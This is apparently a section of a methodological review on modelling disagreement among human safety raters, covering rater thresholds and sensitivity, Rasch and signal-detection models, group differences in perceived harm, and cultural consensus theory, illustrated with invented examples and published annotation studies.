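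Hierarchical rater models deal with the problem by modeling ratings in two stages. Patz, Junker and colleagues developed the original version for school tests in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (2002). Each answer to a question has an unobserved "ideal rating", the category that an error-free rater would choose. One stage relates the ideal ratings to the underlying trait, here harm, and the other describes how each rater departs from them. Adding raters makes the ideal rating more certain, but only adding questions provides new evidence about harm. The severity parameter in this version has the reverse sign, so a high value means higher scores.

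DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, describes raters with signal detection theory instead. If η is the ideal rating, rater r's score X follows

logit P(X ≥ k) = dᵣη − cᵣₖ

The precision dᵣ is the rater's sensitivity, and the criteria cᵣₖ are the thresholds. Suppose η is 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful, and a rater flags 20% of harmless items and 90% of harmful ones. Then c = −logit(0.20) = 1.39, and d = logit(0.90) + c = 3.58. This d is on the logistic scale, so it is about 1.7 times the usual d′. On the scale from harmless (0) to harmful (1), the rater's threshold is c/d = 0.39. This is below the midpoint of 0.5, so the rater is fairly strict.

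Dawid and Skene's 1979 method assumes that each item belongs to one of a few true categories rather than lying on a scale. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater chooses each answer for items in each category. The algorithm starts with a guess at each item's category, usually the majority vote, and uses these guesses to estimate how common each category is and to fill in each rater's matrix. It then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability that each item belongs to each category, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

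A confusion matrix gives d′ and c directly, because its rows contain the hit and false-alarm rates. The matrix below is for an invented rater who can answer safe, unsure or unsafe.

| Invented example: estimated true category | Safe | Unsure | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Harmful | 10% | 20% | 70% |

If only "unsafe" counts as a flag, the hit rate is 0.70 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05, so d′ is 2.17 and c is 0.56. If "unsure" counts too, the rates are 0.90 and 0.20, so d′ is 2.12 and c is −0.22. The rater's sensitivity is almost the same at both cutoffs, while the criterion moves from lenient to strict.

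The estimated categories replace a reference label, but they are based on the raters' collective judgments. If most raters have a high threshold, the method will probably assign borderline items to the harmless category, and a strict minority will appear to make many false alarms. The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent within a category. Harm ratings are likely to violate this assumption, since some harmless items look worse than others and will mislead several raters at once. Two raters who make the same mistakes can then both look more accurate than they are.

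| Model | Separate threshold for each rater | Separate sensitivity for each rater | Separate use of the scale for each rater | What the model estimates for each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch with rater thresholds | yes | no | yes | position on a harm scale |
| Graded response with rater parameters | yes | yes | no | position on a harm scale |
| Generalized many-facet Rasch | yes | yes | yes | position on a harm scale |
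| Hierarchical with signal detection | yes | yes | yes | ideal category for each question, and a position on a harm scale |
| Dawid and Skene | within the matrix | within the matrix | within the matrix | category |

A hierarchical model is a natural choice for DICES, which has many questions per conversation. The model at the start of this section is usually enough for a single yes/no question, and confusion matrices suit unordered categories, such as types of policy violation.

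### Habits in using the scale

Some raters seldom use the ends of a scale, a habit psychometricians call centrality. Others prefer the ends, a habit called extremity. Either habit can look like a difference in sensitivity or strictness. The next table shows four invented raters who score harm from 0 to 4. A threshold here is the level of harm at which a rater is equally likely to give either of two neighbouring scores.

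| Invented rater | Slope | Thresholds | Middling item (θ = 0): share of 2s | Middling item: share of 0s and 4s | Severe item (θ = 2): mean score | Severe item: share of 4s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 56% | 2% | 3.7 | 72% |
| Centrality | 2 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 79% | under 1% | 3.0 | 11% |
| Extremity | 2 | 0.5, 0.2, −0.2, −0.5 | 8% | 67% | 4.0 | 99% |
| Low sensitivity | 0.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 30% | 22% | 3.2 | 44% |

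The central and insensitive raters have similar mean scores, both averaging 3 or slightly more on the severe item, but they differ in how much their scores vary. The central rater gives the middling item a 2 nearly four times out of five, while the insensitive rater's scores for it span the whole scale. A model that gives each rater their own slope and thresholds can use this difference to tell them apart.

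These habits matter most when a project converts scores into flags. If only a 4 counts as harmful, the central rater flags the severe item 11% of the time and seems very lenient. If a 3 is enough, the same rater flags it 89% of the time. A cultural difference in willingness to use the top of a scale could easily look like a difference in how much harm people tolerate.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's estimated thresholds, with larger values indicating more centrality. Elsewhere they associate avoiding the ends of the scale with closely spaced thresholds, but in their model widely spaced thresholds keep a rater in the middle. The central rater in the table has a standard deviation of 2.6, and the ordinary rater has one of 1.3. In their data, a rater's estimates often varied a lot depending on which system had written the summaries, and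 many estimates came from small samples. A rater who has given only two or three scores at one end of the scale provides little information about the threshold there. Yes/no ratings have only one threshold, so neither habit can be detected from them.

### Comparing the models

A model with more parameters always fits the ratings it was trained on at least as well, so the comparison has to use something else. A workable procedure for yes/no ratings fits four models in order:

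1. All raters share one threshold and one slope.
2. Each rater has their own threshold.
3. Each rater also has their own slope.
4. Thresholds and log slopes vary around separate averages for each group.

With graded ratings, an additional step between the second and third lets each rater have their own spacing of thresholds. Without it, the slopes may partly reflect centrality. Software makes these comparisons fairly easy. For example, *Hierarchical Rater Model Based on Signal Detection Theory (HRM-SDT)*, a help page for the R package sirt, documents options for DeCarlo's model that hold criteria and precision equal across raters or let them vary by rater.

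To compare the models, the analyst hides some ratings, fits each model to the rest, and averages the log probability it assigns to the hidden ratings. For the first three models, the analyst can choose these ratings at random. The fourth model uses raters' groups, so the analyst should hide all the ratings from some raters and check whether knowing a new rater's group improves the predictions.

Even a large difference in sensitivity may improve the average log score only slightly. In the crossing-curves example, with equal numbers of mild and severe items, the best equal-slope model predicts that both groups will flag 11.5% of mild items and 88.5% of severe ones. Its average log score is −0.357. The true model scores −0.333, although one group is twice as sensitive as the other. Over 5,000 ratings, that difference adds up to 119 log units, which is overwhelming evidence for unequal slopes.

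Posterior checks show where a model goes wrong. The analyst simulates new ratings from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones, for example by each group's flag rate on mild, middling and severe items. In the same example, the simulated groups would each flag about 11.5% of the mild items, while the real groups flag 5% and 18%. Checking only the overall flag rate would miss this mismatch, because that rate is 50% for everyone.

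Some evidence suggests that these comparisons find the right cause. Uto and Ueno simulated ten raters, then replaced half of some raters' ratings with either random categories or one of two favourite categories. When ratings were random, models with rater slopes did better on the criteria that estimate predictive fit. When raters had favourite categories, models with rater-specific thresholds did best, and adding slopes helped little by one criterion. The other criterion relied on a notoriously unstable harmonic-mean approximation, so it deserves less weight.

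### How many ratings a slope needs

Estimating slopes takes more data than estimating thresholds. In another of Uto and Ueno's simulations, every rater scored every performance on a five-point scale. The true slopes had a median of 1, and about two-thirds lay between 0.37 and 2.7.

| Ratings per rater | Typical error in slope | Typical error in severity |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
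| 200 | 0.18 to 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.08 |

So a slope estimated from 500 ratings was about as accurate as a severity estimated from 90. The ranges come from only ten simulated datasets per condition, so their second decimal place is not very reliable.

In a rough best-case calculation for yes/no ratings, the standard error of a rater's slope is about 0.37 with 50 ratings, 0.19 with 200 and 0.12 with 500. The calculation assumes that the analyst knows each item's harm exactly, that the items are spread around the rater's threshold with a standard deviation of 1, and that the rater's slope is 1. In practice the standard error will be larger because item harm is itself an estimate. Sparse designs make the estimates less accurate still. In simulations, Zhou's *Studies of Extensions of HRM-SDT for Constructed Responses* recovered the parameters of a signal detection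 rater model excellently when every rater scored everything, but only reasonably well in an incomplete design.

About 200 ratings per rater therefore seems a sensible minimum for discussing individual slopes, and 500 would be better. DIVE raters each rated only about 50 images. Group averages can be estimated more precisely than individual slopes. Suppose log slopes vary within groups with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented value), and each of two groups has 25 raters with 350 ratings each, much like the larger groups in DICES-350. Under the same best-case assumptions, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups if one group's typical slope was 1.3 times the other's.

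### The Rasch objection

Many researchers in the Rasch tradition would refuse to take the third step in this procedure. Kennedy and colleagues' concern about crossing curves is part of a broader principle that comparing two raters should give the same answer whichever items they judged. On this view, raters who don't fit the model need better training or clearer questions, and an extra parameter only hides the problem.

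Free slopes also change how the model scores items. If every rater judges every item, a Rasch model ranks items by harm using only the number of flags. A model with slopes adds up the slopes of the raters who flagged each item, so one flag from a rater with a slope of 2 counts as much as two flags from raters with a slope of 1. The most serious objection to this in safety annotation is probably that slopes depend on agreement with the pool, so a minority of raters who see harm in different items can get low slopes and lose influence on the scores.

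The information a rating provides about an item's harm grows with the square of the slope. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* limits slopes to a maximum of 1 because otherwise the model could treat one rater as 100 times as informative as another, which would make the estimates unstable.

The usual argument for rater slopes is that raters differ in sensitivity whether or not the model allows it. Mignemi and colleagues call the assumption of equally consistent raters potentially unrealistic. When Uto and Ueno replaced half the ratings of 60% of raters with random ones, the typical error in the estimated quality of performances was 0.26 standard deviations without rater slopes and 0.18 with them. However, the correlation with the true values rose only from 0.96 to 0.98, so the ranking was good either way. Where raters were consistent, the extra parameters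 could make the scores less accurate, because slopes help only if the better fit outweighs the added estimation error.

Much of the dispute goes away once the analyst separates comparing groups from scoring items. The analyst needs slopes to find out whether two groups differ in strictness or sensitivity, but can still choose to give every rater equal weight when scoring the items. If the estimated slopes are nearly equal, the Rasch model is simpler and loses little. Otherwise, it is better to report the gap between groups at several levels of harm than as a single difference in severity.

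### Harm in veterinary advice

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) shows what rater-specific thresholds can do without slopes. Fifteen veterinary students and practitioners rated 4,068 claims from AI-written answers to veterinary questions. They judged how much harm could follow if a claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). Each claim received three ratings, at least one from a practitioner. Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.467, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

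Kartáč and colleagues fitted a Rasch model in which each rater had their own thresholds. The thresholds differed substantially between raters, but most raters were fairly similar in overall severity. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how raters use the scale, more than from how severe they are overall. One student's thresholds were out of order. Reliability was 0.99 for the raters and 0.76 for the claims, which is unsurprising because each rater gave about 800 ratings and each claim received three.

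Kartáč and colleagues call a rater's position in this model "sensitivity" to harm, but it measures strictness. The model assumes that all raters have the same slope. The researchers conclude that the raters used the scale differently rather than scoring inconsistently, because every rater's infit and outfit lay between 0.4 and 1.2. This evidence is encouraging but indirect. With about 800 ratings per rater, the researchers could have estimated the slopes and tested the conclusion.

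Kartáč and colleagues also used the model to calculate adjusted scores. They averaged the raters' thresholds to describe a typical rater, and a claim's adjusted score is the score this rater would be expected to give it. A claim with an adjusted score of 3.43 has an even chance of getting a 4 or more from the typical rater, so they used 3.43 as the cutoff for high harm. The adjustment removes differences between raters but keeps any habit they share. The raters as a group used 1 and 5 much less than the middle scores, so the typical rater does too.

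### Racism in comments on immigration

*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) estimated both a slope and a threshold for each annotator. Ten annotators each read the same 3,000 social media comments about immigration and marked whether each was racist. The strictest flagged 1,575 comments and the most lenient 379, and agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389). The model also grouped the annotators into clusters, each with its own scale of racism, and inferred the number of clusters from the data.

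It found two clusters, of six and four annotators, whose scales had a correlation of 0.60. The model uses the form described earlier, multiplying a position on the scale by the slope and then subtracting the published threshold γ. An annotator is therefore equally likely to say yes or no at γ divided by the slope, although the paper describes that point as γ itself. The last column of the table gives the corrected values.

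| Annotator | Cluster | Slope | Published γ | Racism at which the annotator flags half the time (standard deviations from the average comment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1.47 | 2.03 | 1.38 |
| A4 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| A5 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| A9 | 1 | 1.68 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| A2 | 2 | 1.53 | 1.68 | 1.10 |
| A10 | 2 | 1.42 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

A5 has a slightly higher γ than A4 but a lower threshold after adjusting for slope. The adjustment is small here because the slopes differ by less than a factor of two, from 1.20 to 2.25 across all ten annotators. Thresholds vary far more and explain most of the fourfold range in flags. The estimates imply about 380 flags for A1 and 1,580 for A10, very close to the actual counts, although almost any model with a separate threshold for each annotator would match these totals.

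Both clusters contain strict and lenient annotators, so the clusters differ in which comments seem racist to them rather than in how many. A8's slope of 1.89 is close to A4's 2.00, but A8 is in the second cluster, so the two slopes refer to different orderings of the comments. A model with one scale would probably have given some annotators in the smaller cluster lower slopes, making them look less sensitive when they were following a different ordering.

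The evidence for two scales is suggestive. Cucco and colleagues found that a version with correlated scales predicted the ratings better than one with uncorrelated scales (a log score of −11,385 against −14,038, or a typical probability per rating of 0.68 against 0.63), but they report no comparison with a single scale. The model also assigns each annotator entirely to one cluster, so it cannot represent someone whose view lies between two clusters.

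The comments on which the clusters disagreed contained more political language and more personal commentary on the news. The annotators had similar social and demographic backgrounds, so people whom a project would record as one group can still differ in which items they find harmful.

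## Testing whether groups see harm in different items

The annotators of the immigration comments fell into clusters that nobody had defined in advance. Usually, researchers have already recorded their raters' groups and want to know whether those groups see harm in different items. If two groups differ only in their decision thresholds, the gap between them in logits is the same on every kind of item, which an analyst can test.

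### The same gap on every topic

In a Rasch model where a higher severity parameter means a rater flags less, lowering that parameter by 0.8 for everyone in group B adds 0.8 to their log-odds of flagging each item, whatever its subject. The gap in percentage points still varies between items, because the same shift in log-odds changes a rate less when the rate is near 0% or 100%.

| Invented example: share flagged | Group A | Group B, lower threshold only | Gap (logits) | Group B, also sees more harm in race items | Gap (logits) |
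|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical items | 10% | 20% | 0.8 | 14% | 0.4 |
| Political items | 30% | 49% | 0.8 | 39% | 0.4 |
| Race items | 50% | 69% | 0.8 | 77% | 1.2 |

When two groups differ only in that one has a lower threshold, the gap between them is 10 percentage points on medical items and 19 on political ones. An analyst who compared percentages would wrongly infer a topic effect.

To test the prediction on real ratings, the analyst chooses item categories in advance and fits two models. Both include a term for each rater and each item, and the second also lets the gap between groups differ by category, as the race-by-topic terms did for DICES. If the second model better predicts ratings left out of the fitting, one threshold per group is not enough to explain the ratings. Each rater's overall strictness cancels out of the comparison between categories, because the same person rated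 items in both. Letting the gap also vary among items in the same category prevents the analyst from mistaking a few unusual conversations for a topic effect.

A gap on a single item is poor evidence that two groups see harm in different items. On the lynching conversation, the gap between Black and White raters is 1.4 logits, with a standard error of about 0.6. If the two groups had identical views of all 350 conversations in DICES-350, about eight conversations would still show a gap this large relative to its standard error by chance.

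If both groups have rated every item, the analyst can use each group's ratings to make a separate estimate of each item's harm, then plot one group's estimates against the other's. A difference in threshold moves all the points by the same amount, and a difference in sensitivity changes the slope of the line through them. Item-specific shifts scatter the points around the line more than estimation error alone would. Educational testers use a similar method to check exam questions. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) estimates each question's difficulty separately for two groups of students, links the estimates to a common scale and compares them in logits.

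A difference in sensitivity can still look like a topic effect if most of the severe items concern one topic. Comparing mild and severe items within each topic distinguishes the two explanations. In the first row of the next table, both groups have a threshold of 0, but the slope is 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B. Mild items have a harm of −1 and severe items have a harm of 1.

| Invented example: gap in logits, B minus A | Mild, race | Severe, race | Mild, other | Severe, other |
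|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is more sensitive | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B sees more harm in race items | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a clear result shows only how the groups differ on some items relative to others. In the last column of the first table, group B could be 0.4 logits stricter in general and see an extra 0.8 logits of harm in race items. It could also be 1.2 logits stricter in general and see 0.8 logits less harm in everything else. Or group A could see unusually little harm in race items. All three descriptions predict the same ratings, so the analyst can choose among them only by assuming that the groups agree about the harm in some items.

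### Hate speech against Black and white people

Differential rater functioning occurs when a rater's severity parameter changes with the kind of item. Sachdeva and colleagues looked for it in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, sorting the comments by the group they targeted.

The analysis began with individual comments that more than 50 people had rated. One was an insult aimed at a Black woman. Black annotators found it more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white annotators did, but the two groups gave similar answers about whether it called for violence. So the gap can depend on the question as well as the comment, although two groups can't differ much on a question that nearly everyone answers the same way.

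Most comments have too few ratings to be tested individually, so Sachdeva and colleagues combined ratings from many comments, using three techniques based on the many-facet Rasch model.

The first technique fits separate models to the comments that target Black people and those that target white people, holding the difficulty of each survey question constant. Each rater j then has two severity parameters, and the difference between them is the rater's lean:

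Δαⱼ = αⱼ(white-targeting) − αⱼ(Black-targeting)

Raters with high severity give low hatefulness ratings, so a positive lean means the rater gives higher ratings to Black-targeting comments than to equally hateful white-targeting ones. The odds of choosing the next higher answer change by a factor of e raised to the power of the lean.

The second technique fits one model to both kinds of comment and adds a term βⱼₘ for each rater j and target m:

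log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τ_k + βⱼₘ

The other terms are the same as in the basic model. A positive β means the rater gave that target higher ratings than the rater's general severity would predict. Unlike the first technique, this one provides a significance test for each rater and target.

The third technique replaces βⱼₘ with a term μₗₘ for each combination of the rater's group l and the target m. All raters in a group share the term, so it can cover groups with too few ratings for individual estimates. Each rater keeps their own severity parameter, which accounts for general strictness.

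The first technique used 4,276 raters who had judged both Black-targeting and white-targeting comments. The median lean was 0.35 logits among Black raters and −0.03 among white raters (p = 0.00013 for the difference). At these medians, a Black target multiplies the odds of a higher rating by 1.42 for Black raters and 0.97 for white raters. Suppose a Black rater with the median lean is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers about a white-targeting comment. For an equally hateful Black-targeting comment, that rater would choose the higher of the two 59% of the time.

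The white raters' median is not very informative by itself. If each fit set the average severity to zero, as is common, the average lean must also be close to zero, and white raters, as the largest group, would tend to have a median near that average. The difference between the two medians, 0.38 logits, is the better measure. This effect is modest and in the opposite direction from what the paper's phrase "more lenient" suggests.

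Leans varied widely within both groups, but much of that spread is probably noise. The white-targeting comments received 7,333 ratings, or at most 1.7 for each of the 4,276 raters. Ten answers about one or two comments can't show how a person reacts to the whole category. The medians are more reliable because they combine data from many people.

The rater-by-target terms showed a similar pattern. More Black than white raters had positive terms for Black-targeting comments, and the reverse was true for white-targeting ones. Most individual terms were not significant, but the contrast between Black and white raters was sharper among those with p-values below 0.10. Leans calculated from these terms correlated at 0.77 with those from the separate fits. Because both came from the same ratings, this shows that the techniques agree, not that individual leans are stable.

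The third technique estimated 64 terms from 55,603 ratings, one for each pairing of eight racial groups as raters with the same eight as targets. Raters generally gave higher ratings to comments about their own group. This effect was significant for white (p = 0.0001), Black (p = 0.0007), Middle Eastern (p = 0.021) and Asian raters (p = 0.022), but only the results for white and Black raters would survive a Bonferroni correction for testing eight groups. The effect was not significant for Latinx raters, despite plenty of data. These p-values are probably too small, because each person's ten answers are not independent.

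Liberals also leaned more towards Black-targeting comments than conservatives did, women more than men, and non-religious raters more than Christians. Sachdeva and colleagues found that these characteristics correlated only weakly with being Black, so the racial difference does not explain the other differences.

One weakness is that the raters themselves decided whom a comment targeted, and they agreed only moderately about race (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67). If Black raters recognise more indirect references to Black people, their set of "Black-targeting" comments differs slightly from that of other raters.

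Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that majority-group raters should receive training until their ratings match the minority group's, because they lack the minority group's experience. That may be good policy, but it depends on a judgment about whose ratings are right, because the leans show only that the groups differ. White raters also rated comments about their own group higher. Sachdeva and Boudol later estimated the same kind of target terms for language models.

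### Measuring responsiveness without a common scale

All these techniques place every rater on one scale of hatefulness and then test for departures from it. Mishra and colleagues do not assume that raters share a calibrated scale. They compare each group's scores with a yes/no reference label, checking whether items with higher scores are more often labelled harmful and whether items labelled harmful get higher scores than the others.

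Monotonic precision area (MPA) addresses the first. For each score s, the precision is the share of items given exactly that score that the reference calls harmful. The gain at s compares this precision with the best precision reached so far, once for each lower score:

gain(s) = Σ [precision(s) − highest precision among scores 0 to i], for i from 0 to s − 1

MPA is the sum of the gains divided by the maximum possible sum, which is 2 for a scale from 0 to 2 and 6 for a scale from 0 to 4. Negative sums count as 0.

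Weighted recall area (WRA) addresses the second:

WRA = Σ [share of harmful items scored s] × [share of harmless items scored below s]

This sum is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is the same except that it also counts ties as half.

In the next table, three invented raters score the same 60 items from 0 to 2, 30 of which are harmful according to the reference. Rater B distinguishes mild items from the rest but uses 1 and 2 interchangeably. Rater C orders the items exactly as rater A does but has higher thresholds.

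| Invented example | Harmful among items scored 0 | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | MPA | WRA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Rater B, 1 and 2 interchangeable | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Rater C, higher thresholds | 14 of 40 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

Rater A's precisions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The gain at 1 is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the gain at 2 is (0.8 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.9. The gains add up to 1.2, and dividing by 2 gives an MPA of 0.60. For WRA, Rater A gave a 1 to 10 of the 30 harmful items and a lower score to 16 of the 30 harmless ones, which contributes 0.18. Rater A gave a 2 to another 16 harmful items and a lower score to 26 harmless ones, which contributes 0.46.

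### The same ratings against two references

Mishra and colleagues applied both measures to the 30 demographic subgroups in Rastogi and colleagues' image-safety ratings, using the labels of raters trained in safety policy as the reference. Latinx and East-Asian subgroups had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to that of other subgroups. These subgroups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the others, but a higher score from them was a less reliable sign that the policy-trained raters would call an image unsafe.

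The second analysis used the rest of the crowd as the reference, turning their scores into yes/no labels at each cutoff from 1 to 4 and averaging the results. This time the Black subgroups came last on both MPA and WRA, although only the reference had changed. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgment may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, whereas the experts' guidelines cover them.

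A group can have low measured sensitivity because it disagrees with the reference, even when its members agree with each other. Suppose every member of a group flags the same 40 of 100 images, and two references each have 40 images labeled harmful. The group flagged 36 of the harmful images in the first reference, which gives a d′ of 2.8, but only 24 of those in the second, which gives a d′ of 0.9.

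Agreement within a group helps distinguish a different view of harm from careless rating, because careless raters should disagree with one another as much as with outsiders. In the image data, Black raters agreed with one another about as much as members of other ethnic groups did (0.257, within a range of 0.233 to 0.268 across groups), but they agreed with outsiders less than any other ethnic group did (0.230). The ratio of these two figures, 1.12, was the only one among the main demographic groups that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In the 2024 analysis, Rastogi and colleagues found even higher ratios among Black Gen-Z raters (1.38) and Black millennials (1.29). This pattern fits a shared but different ordering of the images better than it fits noise. East-Asian raters had low agreement both within the group (0.233) and with outsiders (0.237), so noise may plausibly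 be part of the explanation for them.

A group's rank also depends on the type of harm. Against the expert labels, Latinx raters had the lowest MPA of the five ethnic groups for sexual images (0.34, compared with 0.45 for White raters). They had the highest combined score (the harmonic mean of MPA and WRA) for images involving bias.

Small differences between groups may be unreliable. The published intervals are all within ±0.01, but with 1,000 images, 30% of them harmful, an AUC of 0.7 would typically have an interval of about ±0.04. Each of the 30 subgroups also gave only about one rating per image, so a subgroup's score for an image is often one person's opinion.

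The second dataset, from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), contains 107,620 online comments scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. Mishra and colleagues again used the remaining crowd as the reference. Subgroups for whom religion was important had lower MPA, as did LGBTQ+ subgroups. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores. The comments came from sites where this age group is the most active, so these raters may have understood the slang and styles of attack better.

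Kumar and colleagues had already found that religious raters were more likely to give high toxicity scores. Strictness could explain some of the religious raters' lower MPA, but probably not all of it. In the invented example, MPA would still fall only from 0.60 to 0.55 if rater C's thresholds were below rater A's by a similar amount, rather than above them. Religious raters may therefore also order the comments differently.

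### The dispute over item response models

Mishra and colleagues argue that item response models force different perceptions onto one scale and treat whatever doesn't fit as error. The models also assume that the probability of a high score always rises with harm, which can hide parts of the scale where a group's higher scores don't correspond to greater harm. In the toxicity data, slopes from a graded response model had a correlation above 0.7 with WRA but below 0.1 with MPA. The model therefore adds little to WRA for measuring sensitivity as a slope, and it misses the ordering failures that MPA detects.

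A modeller could reply that comparing everyone with one reference also puts them on one scale, which the analyst has chosen beforehand. Item response models also don't have to treat differences in perception as error, because an analyst can add group-by-target terms, or several scales, and check whether they improve predictions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends this approach for labelling in general, with researchers first testing whether the labels reflect one underlying variable or several judgments that depend on context.

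The modeller's best argument is that MPA and WRA don't separate sensitivity from strictness. Rater C sees the same differences between items as rater A, yet has a much lower WRA, because C's higher thresholds put more of the harmful items at 0, alongside the harmless ones. Rater C's WRA is even lower than that of rater B, who cannot tell moderate harm from severe harm. In simulations by Mishra and colleagues, WRA also fell considerably when raters shifted some of their scores downwards, while MPA hardly changed. A model with separate slopes and thresholds could attribute the change to the thresholds.

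The modeller therefore has the better case on how to tell strictness from sensitivity. MPA is still useful for finding scores that don't mean what a developer assumes, and the analyst doesn't have to specify in advance which topics might be responsible. For instance, it can show that a 3 from some group is no more likely than a 2 to indicate a policy violation. The analyst then has to look at the images to find out why.

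Mishra and colleagues say that their measures are not meant for excluding groups, but they recommend choosing the most responsive raters within every group when the aim is to apply guidelines. This makes sense if the guidelines define harm correctly. But if a group objects to the guidelines themselves, this selection would keep the members who object least.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

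The question raters answer can change a gap between groups as much as the choice of items can. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) compared image-safety raters' scores for harm to themselves with their scores for harm to others.

| Average score (0 to 4) | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White raters | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Gap | 0.39 | 0.19 |
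| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Gap | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Both gaps shrink by at least half when the question is about other people. A general habit of choosing high numbers would affect both answers, so it can't fully explain the gaps. A low personal threshold for harm still could, because raters who know they object more readily than most people may adjust their second answer.

Wang and colleagues tested whether women and non-White raters were reacting to images of people like themselves. They removed the 350 sexual or gender-related images and measured the gap between each person's two scores again. The gap was smaller for women than for men by 0.155 points on all the images and by 0.140 on the remaining images. If every image had the same number of ratings, the difference between women and men on the removed images would be about 0.18. Removing the 200 images about race and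 nationality also barely changed the difference between White and non-White raters (0.071 before, 0.074 after).

These results look more like a uniform gap between groups than like the hate speech data, where raters tended to react more to items about their own group. But comparing all the images with a subset of them is a weak test, and comparing the removed images directly with the rest would be stronger. The race comparison also averages over four non-White groups and images of many nationalities, which could easily hide a tendency for, say, Black raters to react more to images of Black people.

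The raters' 5,372 comments suggest other kinds of item worth testing. Some raters found distorted faces disturbing, although the instructions did not mention image quality. Others judged the text prompt as well as the image, and considered one harmful but not the other. Nudity sometimes distracted raters from stereotypes in the same image. An analyst who sorts images only into the official categories of sex, violence and bias would miss these differences. For example, if one group objects more to distorted faces, and such faces appear throughout the set, that group would look stricter in general.

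### Testing for a shared ordering

Differential rater functioning tests only the kinds of item that the analyst defined. Comparing how groups rank the same items is a quick, broader check of whether raters share one ordering at all. Rastogi and colleagues did this for the image-safety ratings with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. But noisy ratings also lower such correlations, even when the underlying orderings are identical.

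Cultural consensus theory provides a more systematic test. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed it for anthropologists who know neither the right answers to their questions nor how much each informant knows. The method estimates both from the pattern of agreement. If raters i and j independently follow the same ordering, the expected correlation between their ratings is

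rᵢⱼ = Dᵢ × Dⱼ

Dᵢ is rater i's "competence", meaning how closely their ratings follow the shared ordering. Adding a constant to all of one rater's scores doesn't change a correlation, so general strictness has little effect on it, except when a rater's scores reach the end of the scale.

When all raters share one ordering, a single pattern explains most of their agreement, and the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is much larger than the second. Analysts commonly look for a ratio of at least three. The next table shows 20 invented raters who all follow their own group's ordering equally well. The correlation between two raters is 0.49 if they share an ordering and 0.10 if they don't.

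| Invented example | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 share one ordering | 10.3 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Two groups of 10 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Groups of 18 and 2 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 6.5 |

The test easily detects two equal groups but misses the minority of two raters. In the last row, the two dissenters would also get competence scores less than a quarter of the majority's, although they are just as consistent. Because the method weights each person's answers by competence, they would have little influence on the estimated consensus.

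Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) warn in *Carefully Considering Culture* against treating competence scores as a measure of knowledge. They applied the method to answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, together with answers from ten language models. On some topics, the models had higher competence scores than the people surveyed, which means only that the models' answers were closer to the majority pattern. A low competence score should be interpreted with the same caution as a low d′ or WRA measured against the crowd.

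Later versions of the theory allow for several orderings. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, presented a model that detects multiple cultures in ratings on a continuous scale. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, set out its assumptions. Rater i belongs to one of several cultures, each with its own value T for every item k. The rater perceives that value with some error ε, then converts the perception into a response:

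perception = Tₖ + ε, with standard deviation λₖ/Eᵢ

response = aᵢ × perception + bᵢ

The response here is on a logit scale. λₖ is the item's difficulty, and Eᵢ is the rater's competence, which corresponds to sensitivity. The shift bᵢ raises or lowers all of a rater's responses, so a high value means a strict rater if higher responses mean more harm. The factor aᵢ describes whether the rater spreads responses out or keeps to the middle of the scale. If cultures differ in how much harm they see in particular items, their values of T differ for those items.

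This is a good answer to the complaint that models must place everyone on one scale. The model sorts raters into cultures without using their demographic groups, so the analyst can check afterwards whether Black and White raters, for example, fall mostly into different cultures. If they don't, the groups may still differ in strictness, but demographic group is a poor guide to who sees harm in which items. One limitation is that each rater must belong entirely to one culture, as in the model of the immigration comments.

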